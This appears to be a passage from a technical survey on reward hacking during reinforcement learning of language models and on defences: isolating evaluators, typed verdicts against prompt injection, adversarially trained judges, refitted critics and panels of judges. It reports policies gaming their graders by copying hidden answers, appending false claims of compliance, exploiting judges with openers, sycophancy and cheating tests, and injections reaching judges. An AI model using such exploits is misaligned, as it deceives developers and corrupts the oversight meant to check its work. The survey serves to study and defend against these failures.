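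OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task had not mentioned and copied them. When Thaman removed o3's access to the folder containing the file, it did the task as intended. Across the benchmark, similar restrictions cut the share of runs with exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the success rate. The models had already been trained, so the result doesn't show what a policy would learn from repeated training against the restricted version.

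Reports from training runs suggest that isolating evaluators takes extensive work and is never quite complete. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. Some repaired broken tasks, while others closed leaks, such as feedback that revealed the names of hidden tests.

For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers blocked network access because agents had downloaded newer versions of the software they were supposed to fix. The developers then had an agent search for exploits, and it found many that they had not seen in training and that their earlier clean-up had missed. They repeated the process until the agent found no more.

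These restrictions can remove things that honest work needs, including a project's history. For one set of tasks, *IQuest-Q1* (2026) deletes the history when a task doesn't require it and otherwise checks each command before it runs.

Isolation stops the policy from deleting a test or rewriting a theorem statement, but it doesn't strengthen weak tests or correct a wrong statement.

### Policies that certify their own compliance

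Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, compared judges that only read answers with one that can also run programs. Their system, ReVeR, writes a list of criteria from the user's instruction without seeing any answers. The judge then scores each answer separately, and can use up to three short Python programs to check things like word counts. Each criterion is either a hard rule, worth 0 or 1, or a principle, scored from 0 to 100. The total score is

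$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer satisfies and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles. All the principles together add less than one point, so they can never outweigh a hard rule.

Liu and Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four different rewards. Two came from Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, which are judges that read pairs of answers. The other two came from versions of ReVeR that differ in how their criteria-writing model was trained. IFEval is a test of 541 instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The last column gives scores on the first version of Arena-Hard.

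| Reward | Answers claiming compliance, of 541 | Strict IFEval accuracy | Capitalisation rules broken, on another test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 1 | 72.1% | 4% | 52.9 |
| Rubric-RM, reads | 1 | 75.0% | 34% | 56.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, reads | 56 | 63.4% | 63% | 62.0 |
| ReVeR, runs programs | 2 | 76.0% | 7% | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, criteria writer trained further | 2 | 76.0% | 4% | 56.0 |

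The policy trained with Rubric-ARM learned to end its answers by stating that it had followed the instructions, while following them less often. Some of the underlying answers were acceptable but failed because of the added text. The policy's accuracy rose by 12.0 points to 75.4% under a looser version of IFEval, which also tests each answer without its first line, its last line and its bold or italic formatting.

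This policy scored highest on Arena-Hard, but its lead over the base policy shrank from 9.1 points to 2.5 when the scoring adjusted for style, so most of the apparent improvement came from presentation.

Repeated training against the judge may have been necessary for the exploit. Liu and Wang also used Rubric-ARM in a single round of training on fixed pairs, each containing the best and worst of eight sampled answers, and strict accuracy rose to 73.9%.

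The comparison doesn't prove that running programs caused the difference. Rubric-RM also reads answers without running programs, yet its policy made only one claim of compliance. The reading judges compared pairs of answers and used different criteria, and each policy was trained only once. Liu and Wang call the pattern consistent with reward hacking. Removing the closing claims and having Rubric-ARM judge the answers again would show more directly whether the claims earned reward.

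### Why a count cannot be talked round

In one of Liu and Wang's examples, the user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One answer has 16 and the other has 13. Rubric-ARM ranked the answer with 13 higher in all six comparisons, and its output sometimes stated that only this answer met the requirement. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and ranked the answer with 16 higher every time.

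The program's result depends only on the characters in the answer. A sentence such as "This response contains at least 15 p's" affects the count only through the p's in it, so the policy has to include enough p's to satisfy the rule.

That protection has three limits:

- The judge still writes the program and interprets its output. In the published example, the program contains the answer between triple quotation marks. An answer that included such marks could end the quotation early and crash the program, or even run some of its own text as code. Passing the answer in a separate file would avoid this.
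- A program can check only what the criteria mention. When Liu and Wang trained the model that writes the criteria to predict people's preferences, the share of hard rules for instruction-following tasks fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. The lost criteria included explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.
- Many important criteria are not mechanical. Neither answer in the example named a college, and no letter count could make either of them useful. For the heat-pump question, a program can check length and arithmetic, but not whether a source is reliable or whether the answer omits something important.

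In the data used to train ReVeR's judge, 17.2% of evaluations included a program that crashed or timed out. The judge must score a hard rule 0 when it lacks evidence, so a correct answer can lose its reward because a program failed. Allowing three programs instead of one gives the judge a chance to fix the error.

### Sending verdicts as typed values

A fact-checker that sends the judge a paragraph can pass on an instruction from a web page. Restricting its output to "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence" prevents this. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) applies this idea to agents. A model that cannot take actions reads the untrusted text and passes only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which takes the actions. The design also limits the length of lists of these values, because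 a long series of numbers could encode a message.

They tested three agents with and without this restriction:

| Agent | Injections that succeeded, unrestricted | Injections that succeeded, restricted | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

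The bug-fixing agent lost the most because, instead of the bug report, it received only a category, an estimate of the fix's size and the locations of suspicious code. Its design includes a judge that reads the report, compares possible repair plans and returns only the number of the best one. Jacob and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the judge's choice, and they did not train a policy in any of the experiments.

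Ordinary code has to enforce the types, because a model told to return only a number might still write a sentence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach with results from attacks meant to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check in application code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result may not fully carry over to evaluators, because a program can recognise a known secret much more easily than a false verdict.

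Typed values stop instructions from being passed on, but the verdict can still be false. In the earlier example of the unreliable page, the fact-checker would still send "supported", and the exploit would still earn 1.46 rewards per training step. A forged verdict in the policy's answer can also still affect the score if the judge reads the answer, but not if a formula computes the score from the typed values alone.

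Combining scores from several sources can limit the harm from one bad source. The shopping agent scores each product review for how strongly it supports the product, then takes the median. A single planted review can shift the median only slightly when there are many others. A fact-checker could do the same with passages from independent websites, although this wouldn't help if they all repeated the same error.

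If the fact-checker cites its evidence, the judge can catch false verdicts. Suppose the fact-checker reports verdicts such as "claim 7, supported, passage 3", and the judge reads the cited passages and overrules half of the false verdicts. The exploit's rewards would fall from 1.46 per step to 0.73. But the passages are free text, so reading them exposes the judge to any instructions they contain.

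One solution is to have a program confirm that the passage exists and identify the website it came from. A separate model can then read the passage and answer a fixed question, such as whether it gives test results for the temperature in the claim. The judge would receive only a yes or no. But the judge must also act on that evidence, and the judges Shah and colleagues studied often accepted a false record even when given the relevant documents.

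A critic's objections are harder to convert into typed values than a fact-checker's verdicts. A fixed list could include "ignores running costs", but the most useful objection may be one nobody anticipated, such as that the answer relies on tests of a heat pump designed for mild climates. An "other" category would flag a problem without identifying it. Free-text explanations from the critic would identify the problem, but they would again give text planted in the answer a way to reach the judge.

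## Training evaluators against attacks and keeping them current

Isolation controls what reaches an evaluator, but the fact-checker still has to read passages and the critic the answer. If either accepts bad work, the developer has to change how it judges. The developer can add known exploits to the evaluator's training data, train an attacker to find new ones, or keep retraining the evaluator on the policy's current outputs.

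### Adding known exploits to the training data

After their policy had collapsed into writing "Thought process:", Zhao and colleagues built judges called Master-RMs to resist such openers. They started from the 160,000 examples behind Multi-sub RM, an existing matcher. Each example contains a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They then made 20,000 more:

1. They drew 20,000 examples at random.
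2. They had GPT-4o mini answer each question step by step.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually just announces what the solution has to find.
4. They labelled every one of these sentences as a wrong answer.

They checked that none of the new examples matched the ten test strings, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples. Multi-sub RM has the same base model, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of the truncated answers.

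| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Multi-sub RM, ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B, with truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The ordinary examples accounted for most of the fall in the average. The truncated answers affected the worst case more, and the worst case matters more for training. Under GRPO, an exploit spreads only if it passes more often than the average answer, so a string that passes 2.9% of the time can spread only on questions where fewer than 2.9% of answers pass.

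Ordinary examples don't always give this protection, as the matcher fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues showed.

The rates in the table come from testing fixed strings, not from training a policy against the new judge. Phrases similar in meaning to a known string can also fool a judge. When Zhao and colleagues searched for such variants of their test strings, they found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as the answer to 16.1% of grade-school arithmetic problems.

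### A Hacker and an Auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use a language model to search for exploits that nobody has listed. They train this model, the Hacker, against a fixed reward model, and at the same time train a small network, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's exploits. The Auditor's input is the reward model's internal activations just before the final score, not the response itself. From these it estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good.

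The Hacker maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}$$

The first term is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second is close to zero when the Auditor rates the response as genuine, and falls as that rating drops. With the published weight of 0.5, a drop in $A$ from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the Hacker's reward by about 1.1 points. The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

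The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Responses that people preferred serve as the genuine ones. The Hacker supplies the exploits, but some of its high-scoring responses may simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with the score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the one that people preferred. $C$ is high if, in the reward model's activations, the Hacker's response differs from a rejected response in the same direction as the preferred response does. $S$ is therefore high when the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one but differs from the rejected one in another direction. The Auditor's training loss has one term that penalizes wrong probabilities and another that pulls examples of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart.

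Afterwards, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severely a low value from the Auditor reduces the reward. In a test on high-scoring responses, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. If $\gamma$ is 2, a response with a value of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a value of 0.21 keeps 4%.

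They tested this on three known problems: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing overlong summaries, and cheating on visible programming tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Two other models of similar size gave the same ordering.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Average summary length | Programs that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
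| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

The gated policy stayed useful. It scored 78.6 for helpfulness, compared with 79.2 with the reward model alone, and solved slightly more programming problems.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to the Auditor checking every response throughout training, whereas they call the retrained reward model a one-time fix. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so it is a one-time fix too. Its access to the reward model's activations may matter more, since the reward model's own scores for genuine responses and exploits were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89.

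The method needs a reward model that stays fixed and whose internals the developer can read, so it doesn't work with a judge the developer can only access through an API. It also transfers poorly between some kinds of exploit. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length scored only 0.58 and 0.55 at detecting cheating programs, where guessing would score 0.5.

### An attacker for step-by-step checkers

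Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set up a similar contest for PRMs. A generator takes a correct step from a mathematics solution and rewrites it, trying to make it wrong without the PRM noticing. The two models receive these payoffs:

| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's payoff | PRM's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
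| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator loses a point whenever the step remains correct, so it can't succeed by changing nothing. Each model maximises

$$U' = U - \tau\,\mathrm{KL} + c_H H$$

where $U$ is its average payoff, the KL term again limits drift from the starting model, and $H$ is the entropy, or variety, of its outputs. Without some reward for variety, the generator might settle on a single trick. Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither model can gain by changing alone, but they don't claim that training reaches it.

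The generator and the PRM both started as Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the PRM's training examples were correct steps from the MATH dataset, and the other half came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect older exploits.

Juneja and colleagues report that models guided by the resulting PRM were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest rival PRM, and 5.3 points more accurate on problems unlike the training data. Averaging each guided model's five main mathematics scores gives a smaller lead of 1.8 to 2.9 points over a method called ReST-MCTS. The new PRM had no advantage on MATH500, the test most similar to its training problems.

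In these tests, the PRM chose among at most five candidates for each step of a solution. Reinforcement learning would put it under much more pressure, because a policy has thousands of attempts to find errors the PRM misses. The gains are evidence that the PRM judges steps better, but not that it would remain reliable when used as a reward.

### Refitting the evaluator as the policy changes

Even an evaluator trained against an attacker can go out of date as the policy's answers change. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (October 2026), Han, Hu and Liu compared a frozen evaluator with one that kept learning. They trained a small model of 105 million parameters on Game24, a puzzle in which the player must reach 24 from four given numbers. The model refines every part of its answer together over 64 steps. A network that they call a critic predicts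 from a partly refined answer whether the finished one will pass an exact check. Unlike the critics in a reward pipeline, it does not write objections.

In one run with a frozen critic, the critic's average value on the training batch rose from about 3 logits (a probability of about 95%) to over 80 (practical certainty) between iterations 250 and 1,500. The true success rate on the same batch fell from 78% to 0%. Giving the critic more training before freezing it did not prevent the collapse.

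In the other run, they updated the critic's final layers after every change to the policy, using recent outputs labelled by the exact check. They gave the critic extra updates whenever it became poor at separating successes from failures. Its predictions stayed calibrated, roughly matching the true success rate.

| Critic during training | Best accuracy on new puzzles | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
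| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Final layers refitted | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Whole network refitted | 49.7% | 49.3% |

The policy started at 44.0%, so the frozen critic helped at first.

This policy faced stronger pressure to exploit its evaluator than an ordinary reward creates. Under GRPO, a policy receives scores only for the answers it samples. Han and colleagues instead updated the policy with gradients through the critic, which show which small changes to a partly refined answer would raise the critic's value most. These updates lead the policy directly to the critic's errors, including ones it might never sample. The experiment is strong evidence that a frozen evaluator can fail in this way, but the collapse may not be as fast with ordinary judges.

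Refitting can also fail to keep up with the policy. On Countdown, a similar number puzzle, a simpler version of the critic got worse at telling good answers from bad as the policy changed, and the policy's accuracy began to fall after rising.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, update the reward without retraining its main model. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty to a list each time, and a smaller judge checks every new answer against the list. The reward becomes

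$$r = r_{\mathrm{RM}} - 0.5\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of penalties that apply. A penalty leaves the list when the policy stops triggering it.

On clinical counselling, the benchmark score reached 3.69 when training used the reward model alone, then fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the same late period. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and in a separate creative writing run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. This did not prevent hacking, and adding penalties still improved the results.

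The method usually catches a habit only after it has begun to spread. A new penalty requires evidence from at least two groups of answers, and the large model reads two answers from each of 16 groups. A habit spread evenly across the groups meets that condition in about 13% of checks if it appears in 2% of answers, and in about 84% if it appears in 10%.

Several other systems update the evaluator and the policy together. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes Cooper, which trains a reward model jointly with the policy, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists ARCO, whose criteria for grading each step evolve with the policy. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes APO, which treats training as an alternating contest between the reward model and the policy.

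### Does each patch move the problem elsewhere?

One objection to these defenses is that a policy denied one exploit will find another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning pattern by rule, a different one soon took hold. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) followed 100 rounds of patching in simulated rule systems, such as those for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and exploits kept accumulating to the end. Later exploits often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but looked more compliant, because many patches targeted only the visible wording.

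Some patches hold. The style check that Froger and colleagues added to their phone-task verifier stopped the exploit in follow-up runs. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained agents on a mixture of tasks, and a lenient language-model grader contributed to repeated reward collapses on one type of task. The developers strengthened the programmed checks, shortened attempts and gave zero reward to any malformed tool call, after which training stayed stable from step 170 to 270. Both repairs addressed a general weakness instead of one phrase, though 100 stable steps is a short trial.

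A patch doesn't have to remove every flaw, because a policy exploits only the flaws that its sampled outputs trigger. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate could have replaced the first exploit, but the policy had already stopped producing that pattern. Developers can therefore start with the flaws the policy triggers most often and measure again after each repair, since its outputs will have changed.

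### Rewards that move during training

Retraining an evaluator during a run changes what the policy is aiming at. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, faced this problem with a model that plays chords to a live melody. Rewarded for harmony, it repeated a few safe chords. They added a discriminator, a network trained to tell the policy's chords from those in a dataset of composed music, and paid the policy an extra reward of

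$$-\log(1-D)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that the chords came from the dataset. If the discriminator improves too quickly, it rejects everything and the policy has nothing to learn from.

For the first 200 steps, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when its average reward to the policy rose above 1.0 ($D$ of about 0.63), which meant the policy could fool it reasonably often. The method made the chords more varied and more harmonious. The tests included live sessions with 12 expert musicians.

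Beigi and colleagues use nearly the same schedule for their Auditor. Removing the opening phase raised the share of cheating programs from 18.4% to 25.5%, and keeping 250 past exploits for retraining instead of 1,000 raised it to 25.0%. In the Game24 experiment, refitting the whole critic ended 8 points lower than refitting only its final layers. These results favour gradual updates that retain old examples.

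GRPO also requires the same version of every evaluator to score all the answers in a group, because it compares those answers with each other. Suppose eight equally good answers go to a judge, and a new version that is one point stricter replaces it halfway through. Four answers score 7 and four score 6, so GRPO gives them advantages of about +0.94 and −0.94 despite their equal quality. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that training generators and verifiers together increases the need to keep track of versions.

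### Where the new labels come from

An evaluator can't learn to reject an exploit unless something labels the exploit as bad. Each method relies on a different source:

| Work | Source of the labels | What the labels can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A first sentence alone is not an answer | Exploits that look like complete answers |
| Beigi and colleagues | Human preferences, task measurements and the score $S$ | Exploits that resemble what people prefer |
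| Juneja and colleagues | A program that compares each step with a reference solution | Subtle errors, or correct steps worded differently |
| Han and colleagues | An exact check of the answer | Nothing on these puzzles, but few tasks have such a check |
| Baldo and colleagues | A language model that reads recent answers | Exploits that fool this model too |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether the chords came from the dataset or the policy | Realistic but poor output |

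The truncated answers are a good example of data that can be labelled without a judge. Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled the original 160,000 examples, is easily fooled by such openers. If Zhao and colleagues had also used it to label the truncated answers, its labels might have trained the new judge to accept them.

A stronger model doesn't guarantee good labels either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that models trained with reasoning judges ended up exploiting the stronger reference judge. Retraining the training judge on the reference judge's labels would have taught it to more reliably reward refusals based on invented platform rules.

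Wang and colleagues cite evidence that rewards a model generates entirely for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and conclude that outside human preference data is still necessary. For the heat-pump pipeline, this means paying people to check claims and sources from recent answers each time the fact-checker needs refitting.

### What an attacker can search for

During training, an attacker finds only the exploits that its starting model, tools and reward allow. The KL term keeps the Hacker close to ordinary language, so it may miss exploits that use strange strings. A Hacker that only writes text can't discover that editing a shared file would fool the fact-checker.

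This may matter less than it seems if the attacker resembles the policy. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies exploit a verifier through behaviour they can reach and the verifier scores too highly, and an attacker that starts from the same model can reach much of the same behaviour. Attackers also sometimes learn behaviour that their training didn't reward. For example, a Hacker trained only to cheat on programs raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 36.2% to 58.7%.

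The attacker's reward also matters. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Hacker on the gated reward, the share of its responses that were verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%. Good answers also earn a high gated reward, so the Hacker drifted towards writing them.

The argument from resemblance is weaker if the policy becomes more capable during training or reasons about its graders. An attacker fixed at the start would then represent the policy less well each week, and the developer would have to restart the attacker from a recent checkpoint.

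### Retraining one component of a pipeline

In the heat-pump pipeline, the fact-checker wrongly accepts answers that cite an unreliable web page, and these answers earn 1.46 rewards per training step. Suppose the developer labels them as bad and retrains the judge on them. The judge receives the fact-checker's verdict of "supported" but not the page itself. It might learn to recognise the website's name in the citation, which would work until the policy cited a different site. Or it might learn to give less weight to all "supported" verdicts, and honest answers would then get less credit for the many verdicts that are correct.

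The useful repair is to retrain the retriever to stop choosing misleading pages, or the fact-checker to stop treating them as reliable. Replacing each component's output in turn, as in the earlier diagnosis, shows which one to retrain. An attacker built for the retriever would need to write claims that bring up misleading passages, and the labels on its examples would need to rate the quality of the passages as well as the truth of the claims.

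Retraining one component also changes the inputs that later components receive. Suppose the developer tuned the judge with a lenient fact-checker, then made the fact-checker stricter, so that it now marks many specialised claims as "no evidence". Two answers each make 12 true claims:

| Answer | Supported before retraining | Supported after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-known claims | 11 | 11 |
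| Half well-known, half specialised | 10 | 7 |

The judge used to score these answers almost equally. Now it scores the second one lower, and GRPO pushes the policy towards familiar facts, even though the new fact-checker is better at rejecting bad pages. The developer should therefore run stored groups of answers through the old and new versions, and retune the judge if good answers now rank lower.

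No published study appears to have jointly trained several evaluators in one pipeline to resist attacks. The closest work trains a pair of models, such as the verifier and meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2. A developer could reward an attacker for the pipeline's final score, which would favour the weakest route, then retrain the component responsible for each successful attack. It is unknown whether this process would stabilise, because retraining each component would change the inputs of the others while the policy was also changing.

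## Rotating and combining evaluators, and limiting what the policy learns

Retraining an evaluator requires fresh labels each time the policy changes. A developer can instead assign several evaluators to the same job and either pick one at random for each group of answers (rotation) or reward only the answers that all of them accept. The developer can also leave the evaluators as they are and limit what the policy learns from answers that look like exploits.

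### Drawing one evaluator at random

Suppose one of $k$ evaluators accepts an exploit with probability $f$ and the others always reject it. With rotation, the exploit passes with probability $f/k$. If there are four evaluators and the weak one always accepts the exploit, the exploit passes 25% of the time.

If each evaluator accepts a share $q$ of all answers to a prompt, the exploit still beats the average answer, and so spreads under GRPO, only if

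$$\frac{f}{k} > q$$

In this example, the exploit dies out on questions where 40% of answers pass but still spreads, at about a fifth of the speed, on questions where only 5% pass.

In the experiment with planted exploits, a lone "{" earned 4.33 expected rewards per step from one judge. Rotating that judge with three others that always reject "{" would cut this to 1.08, below the 1.92 of the weakest exploit that took hold in the main runs. But those runs lasted only 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues also built an artificial judge, which the policy exploited in a run with about 300 rewarded answers. At 1.08 per step, a policy would collect that many in about 278 steps.

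Averaging the four evaluators' scores protects less than rotating the evaluators. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, and one of them is an exploit that only one evaluator accepts. The exploit scores 0.25 and the others score 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if all four evaluators had accepted it. With rotation, it gets that advantage in one group out of four and none in the rest.

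Rotation also changes which exploits succeed. A trick that always fools one evaluator out of four passes 25% of the time, while a trick that fools each of them half the time passes 50%. Training therefore favours exploits of weaknesses that the evaluators share.

In a pipeline, the developer has to rotate the component that the policy is exploiting. Answers citing the unreliable heat-pump page earn 1.46 rewards per step because the fact-checker accepts the page. Rotating four judges might change little, because they would all receive the same "supported" verdict from the fact-checker. If four retrievers took turns and only one found the page, the figure would fall to 0.37, but retrievers that search the same web may all find it.

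### Requiring every evaluator to accept

A veto, which requires every evaluator to accept an answer, is stricter. If $k$ evaluators make independent errors, a veto lets through $\text{FPR}^k$ of the wrong answers and $\text{TPR}^k$ of the correct ones, where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that one evaluator accepts. In the table's example, each of four evaluators accepts 30% of a certain kind of wrong answer and 90% of correct answers.

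| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one at random | 30% | 90% |
| All must accept, independent errors | 0.8% | 65.6% |
| All must accept, half of each one's errors common to all | 15.1% | 76.5% |
| All must accept, identical errors | 30% | 90% |

With independent errors, the veto cuts false acceptances by a factor of 37 but also rejects about a quarter of the correct answers. The third row shows the case where 15% of the wrong answers fool all four evaluators and each evaluator makes the rest of its errors independently. The veto then only halves the false acceptances. A fifth evaluator fooled by the same answers would hardly help, because the false acceptance rate can't fall below 15%.

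Kohli measured how far language-model judges are from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The effective number of independent votes is

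$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391) = 2.18$ votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to reach about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, so no voting rule could have corrected those. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair.

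Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are readings many people share. But the effective number of votes was also 2.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. None of these tests included policy training, which would have searched for the shared errors.

### Panels as training rewards

Researchers first combined evaluators in this way to limit the overoptimisation of reward models. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, summarise findings by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) and Coste and colleagues (2024) that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it, partly because the models in an ensemble shared errors.

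More recently, Yue and Vance ran their own test of a panel of judges as a reward. They trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. At its default setting, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of answers.

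The stricter judges mostly rejected capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 12 correct answers of this kind on its 750 training questions, but it learned from the rejections to refuse the whole category. The table shows the share of former-state capitals that each policy knew before training and refused to give afterward, on questions not used in training.

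| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| One strict judge, Qwen3.5-9B | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five equally strict judges | 85% | 95% |
| The policy's own most common answers before training | 9% | 11% |

The panel failed because its members rejected the same answers. On one set of questions, when one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers, using a more lenient reward. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected.

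These errors were false rejections, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a panel resists exploits. It does show that a shared error can survive a majority vote and spread to new questions, and that a veto can do more harm than $\text{TPR}^k$ suggests, because rejections concentrated on one kind of question can teach the policy to stop answering it.

Some evaluator errors spread to new questions more than others. When a judge rewarded a wrong fact, the policy mostly learned it for that question alone, but it wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs where a grader rewarded length. A developer choosing a panel should therefore check whether its members favour the same style, because a policy can use that style on any question.

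The last row of the table comes from a vote among the policy's own answers. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training, and used the most common one as the answer key if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this did almost as well as the real answer key, but did worse for one overconfident model. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded their policy for agreeing with its own current answers, it collapsed. Voting before training prevents that kind of collapse because the policy cannot change the answer key.

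### Eight passes over the same proof

A veto can also use one evaluator several times. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system for grading advanced mathematical proofs that accepts a proof only if the same verifier accepts it in all eight separate passes. They call this pessimistic verification. It suits proofs because one pass may miss a subtle error that another finds.

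The verifier started as Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which accepted 95.2% of valid proofs and 61.3% of flawed ones in a single pass. Kong and colleagues trained it with GRPO on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On held-out proofs, the full system had an F1 score of 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5. That score reflects the training as well as the eight passes.

The single-pass rates show what repetition could do. The last two columns assume independent errors.

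| Model | Valid proofs accepted, one pass | Flawed proofs accepted, one pass | Valid, eight passes | Flawed, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, before training | 95.2% | 61.3% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 15% | Under 0.01% |

The rule works better with the lenient model, because eight passes by the stricter one would reject most valid proofs. But all eight passes come from the same model, so if it never detects a certain kind of gap, they all miss it and accept the proof. The true rates therefore lie somewhere between the one-pass and eight-pass figures.

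Kong and colleagues used the system to grade a benchmark, not to train a policy. If it were used as a reward, this kind of veto would greatly favour more convincing mistakes. If the policy learned to write flawed proofs that a single pass accepted 95% of the time instead of 61%, the chance of all eight passes accepting such a proof would rise from 2% to about two-thirds, assuming the passes were independent.

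### Changing the criteria during training

Direct tests of rotating judges under reinforcement learning are scarce, and there appear to be none for retrievers or critics. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, can draw the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't fit one fixed wording. It also has a veto that caps the score at 0.2 if the answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved passages. These are design choices and don't show that rotation works.

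The closest test rotates the criteria but keeps a single judge. In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. All answers in a group were scored on the same criteria. The table gives average scores from the stronger reference judge late in training, for Qwen3 models of three sizes.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
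|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
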